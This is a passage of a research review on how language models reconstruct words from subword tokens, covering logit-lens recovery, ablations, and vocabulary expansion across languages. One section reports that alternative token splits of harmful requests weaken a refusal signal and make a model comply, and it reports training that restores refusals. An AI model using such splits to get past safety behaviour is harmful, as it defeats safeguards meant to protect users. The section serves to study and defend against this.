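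The share of tokens a model recovers does not predict accuracy well here. Qwen and Llama recovered almost the same share on ARC-Easy, but Llama's accuracy fell more than fifteen times as much. Llama is the smaller model and may make worse use of the words it recovers, or the recovery score may not measure what matters for accuracy.

Gemma recovered most tokens in early layers, while Qwen and Llama recovered about a quarter early and most of the rest in the middle and late layers. The late recoveries are suspect because the logit lens shows predictions of upcoming text in late layers, and the score counts a token wherever it appears. A model that correctly predicts *gas* after *natural* would get credit for recovering *gas*. The paper reports that its main conclusions hold when a token counts only at its own characters.

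### Removing the word and blocking attention

To find out whether the models use the recovered words, the researchers removed each word's direction from the hidden states at its own characters:

h ← h − (h · w) w,

where w is the word's vector in the unembedding. (This removes the component exactly only if w has length one.) They repeated the removal in every layer from a chosen starting point to the end. Starting early greatly reduced accuracy, while starting late had little effect. In Qwen and Llama, accuracy suffered most when the removal began in layers where only about a quarter of the tokens were readable. The large late rise in recovery therefore seems to matter little for the answer.

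But starting earlier also means intervening in more layers, which could itself cause some of the damage. Removing an unrelated word's direction from the same characters and layers would show how much.

The other intervention tests more directly how the model combines the characters. The researchers blocked only the attention among characters that would normally form one token. At the final *s* of *gas*, the model could then read the earlier words but not the *g* or the *a*. Blocking this attention from an early layer onward lowered accuracy substantially in all three models, while blocking it only in later layers lowered accuracy much less. Blocking it in just the first five layers still lowered recovery in the layers after them.

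This agrees with Busigin and Pinter's finding that early attention carries information from a word's first fragments to its last. Later positions probably don't do all the combining, because they could still read every character. But as the paper writes the formula, the block also stops each character from attending to itself, which might do some harm of its own. The results would be stronger evidence of an effect specific to words if blocking equally short links across word boundaries did less damage.

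### Same meaning, different behaviour

A model can recognise what a text is about under two different splits and still respond to them differently. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) first tested the smallest possible change, cutting a single token in two, at 526 places in 20 sentences. It measured how each cut changed the probability that the base OLMo 2 7B model assigned to a fixed continuation. The median cut lowered that probability by about a tenth (0.11 nats), and 39% of cuts raised it. But a few cuts had much larger effects, and the worst divided the probability by about 56 (4.02 nats).

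They then trained two linear probes on normally split requests to the instruction-tuned model, one to identify which of six topics a harmful request was about and the other to detect a signal linked to refusing it. On alternative splits that can weaken a model's safety behaviour, the topic probe's accuracy fell from 76% to 59%, about the same as on equally fine-grained random splits. The refusal probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 32%, compared with 60% on the random splits. When the researchers added the missing signal back to the hidden state, the model refused 79% of the requests it had previously complied with. The later layers could evidently still act on the signal, but the altered prompt no longer produced enough of it.

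An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, where the first represents the topic and the second triggers a certain behaviour when it exceeds 0.5. The usual split gives (10, 1) and an alternative split gives (10, 0.2). The two states have a cosine similarity of 0.997 and the same topic, but only the one from the usual split triggers the behaviour.

However, the probes don't show that the full meaning survives. Topic is a coarse measure, and a few recognisable words may be enough to identify it. Always choosing the most common topic would score 35%.

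Wolf and colleagues also trained models to respond to alternative splits as they do to the usual one. They altered only the prompt, because altering the output has a cost. If a word appears in two splits equally often in the training output, even a perfect model can't predict which one comes next, and its loss on that word rises by at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. They prove the general form of this:

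minimum loss = loss on the text itself + H(split | text),

where H is the entropy of the choice of split. Splitting the prompt differently adds no such term, because the split carries no information about what should follow.

Training on harmless requests alone reduced the distance between the final-layer states for alternative and usual splits of harmful requests by about three quarters, but the refusal probe's accuracy under the alternative splits stayed at 33%. Accuracy rose to between 79% and 98% when training included harmful requests. Similar hidden states therefore don't guarantee similar behaviour, which limits measures such as canonicity, although canonicity did track next-token predictions on average.

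### Turning rebuilt words into vocabulary entries

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether a rebuilt word can replace its fragments altogether. For each multi-token word, they used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which Llama 2 7B could write out the word from the hidden state at its last token. They saved that state, r, and converted it into an entry for the input vocabulary and another for the output vocabulary. For the input side, they fitted a map T to tokens t that already have an embedding eₜ:

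T = the matrix that minimises Σ ‖T h_ℓ(t) − eₜ‖², with TᵀT = I.

Under this condition, T can rotate or reflect the vectors but not stretch them. The new input entry is Tr + WTr, where W is a correction shared by all the new words. The output entry has its own map and correction. The researchers trained only the two corrections, for up to half an hour on one GPU, without changing the model's own weights.

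For comparison, they applied the same procedure to the average of each word's fragment embeddings. Accuracy in the table is the share of tokens the model predicted correctly.

| | English Wikipedia | Biomedical abstracts | Arabic Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text, original vocabulary | 52.2% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| All text, rebuilt words added | 51.9% | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| All text, averaged fragments added | 47.3% | 47.9% | 21.1% |
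| New words predicted as one token, rebuilt | 17.1% | 18.0% | 40.2% |
| New words predicted as one token, averaged | 7.1% | 12.3% | 11.7% |
| Reduction in sequence length | 10.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% |

With the rebuilt words, overall accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. The model had to predict the following text from one vector per word instead of several fragments, so this is good evidence that the vectors contain what it needs from the words. New text may shorten by less because the researchers chose the words from the test texts.

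The output entries worked less consistently. On English Wikipedia, the expanded model predicted either the new token or the word's original first fragment in 28.4% of cases, while the original model predicted the first fragment in 32.2%. The expanded model often still began to spell out a word that it could have written in one step. In Arabic, when its prediction was right, it almost always used the new token.

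Training may explain some of the Arabic result. There were only about 700 new Arabic words, and Llama 2's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so the shared correction had enough freedom to adjust each word separately. But it had the same freedom with the averaged fragments, which did far worse, so the rebuilt vectors must have contributed something beyond what training added.

### Languages that tokenizers serve badly

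Longer vocabulary entries would help most in languages that need many tokens. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3's tokenizer uses about ten times as many tokens for Odia, an Indian language with its own script, as for the same content in English, even though the number of characters is similar. They tested Kaplan and colleagues' method in 14 languages, mostly with the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, and trained the embeddings further after adding the words.

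For several languages written in non-Latin scripts, starting from rebuilt words gave scores about 20 points higher than other starting points. For languages written in Latin script, starting from averaged fragments gave the best scores, unlike in Kaplan and colleagues' English test. The additional training may have let the averages catch up.

Which words were added also mattered. In five languages whose words are split into many tokens, adding words that the model could already rebuild gave a better balance of accuracy and length than continuing byte-pair encoding, even when the new entries started as simple averages. But byte-pair encoding also adds pieces of words, so part of the benefit could come from adding whole words rather than from choosing ones the model can rebuild. A comparison with equally common words that the model can't rebuild would separate these effects.

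Mehta and colleagues also found that models rebuild parts of words before the whole word. In *Layla*, which the tokenizer splits into `L`, `ay` and `la`, they read out *Lay* at the second token after the first layer and *Layla* at the last token after the fifth. This doesn't establish that the model builds *Layla* from *Lay*, because at the second token `L` and `ay` are the only parts of the word it has read.

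Their own method, FragMend, also adds such parts to the vocabulary. From 1,000 training texts, it found two to three times as many entries as the whole-word method, and token efficiency improved by up to three times for languages such as Burmese. Compared with adding only whole words, accuracy fell slightly in Burmese and Odia but not in Hindi, Gujarati or Serbian. The drop was more consistent in languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic. The researchers attribute this to weaker hidden states, since the new entries can only be as good as the representations the model already builds.
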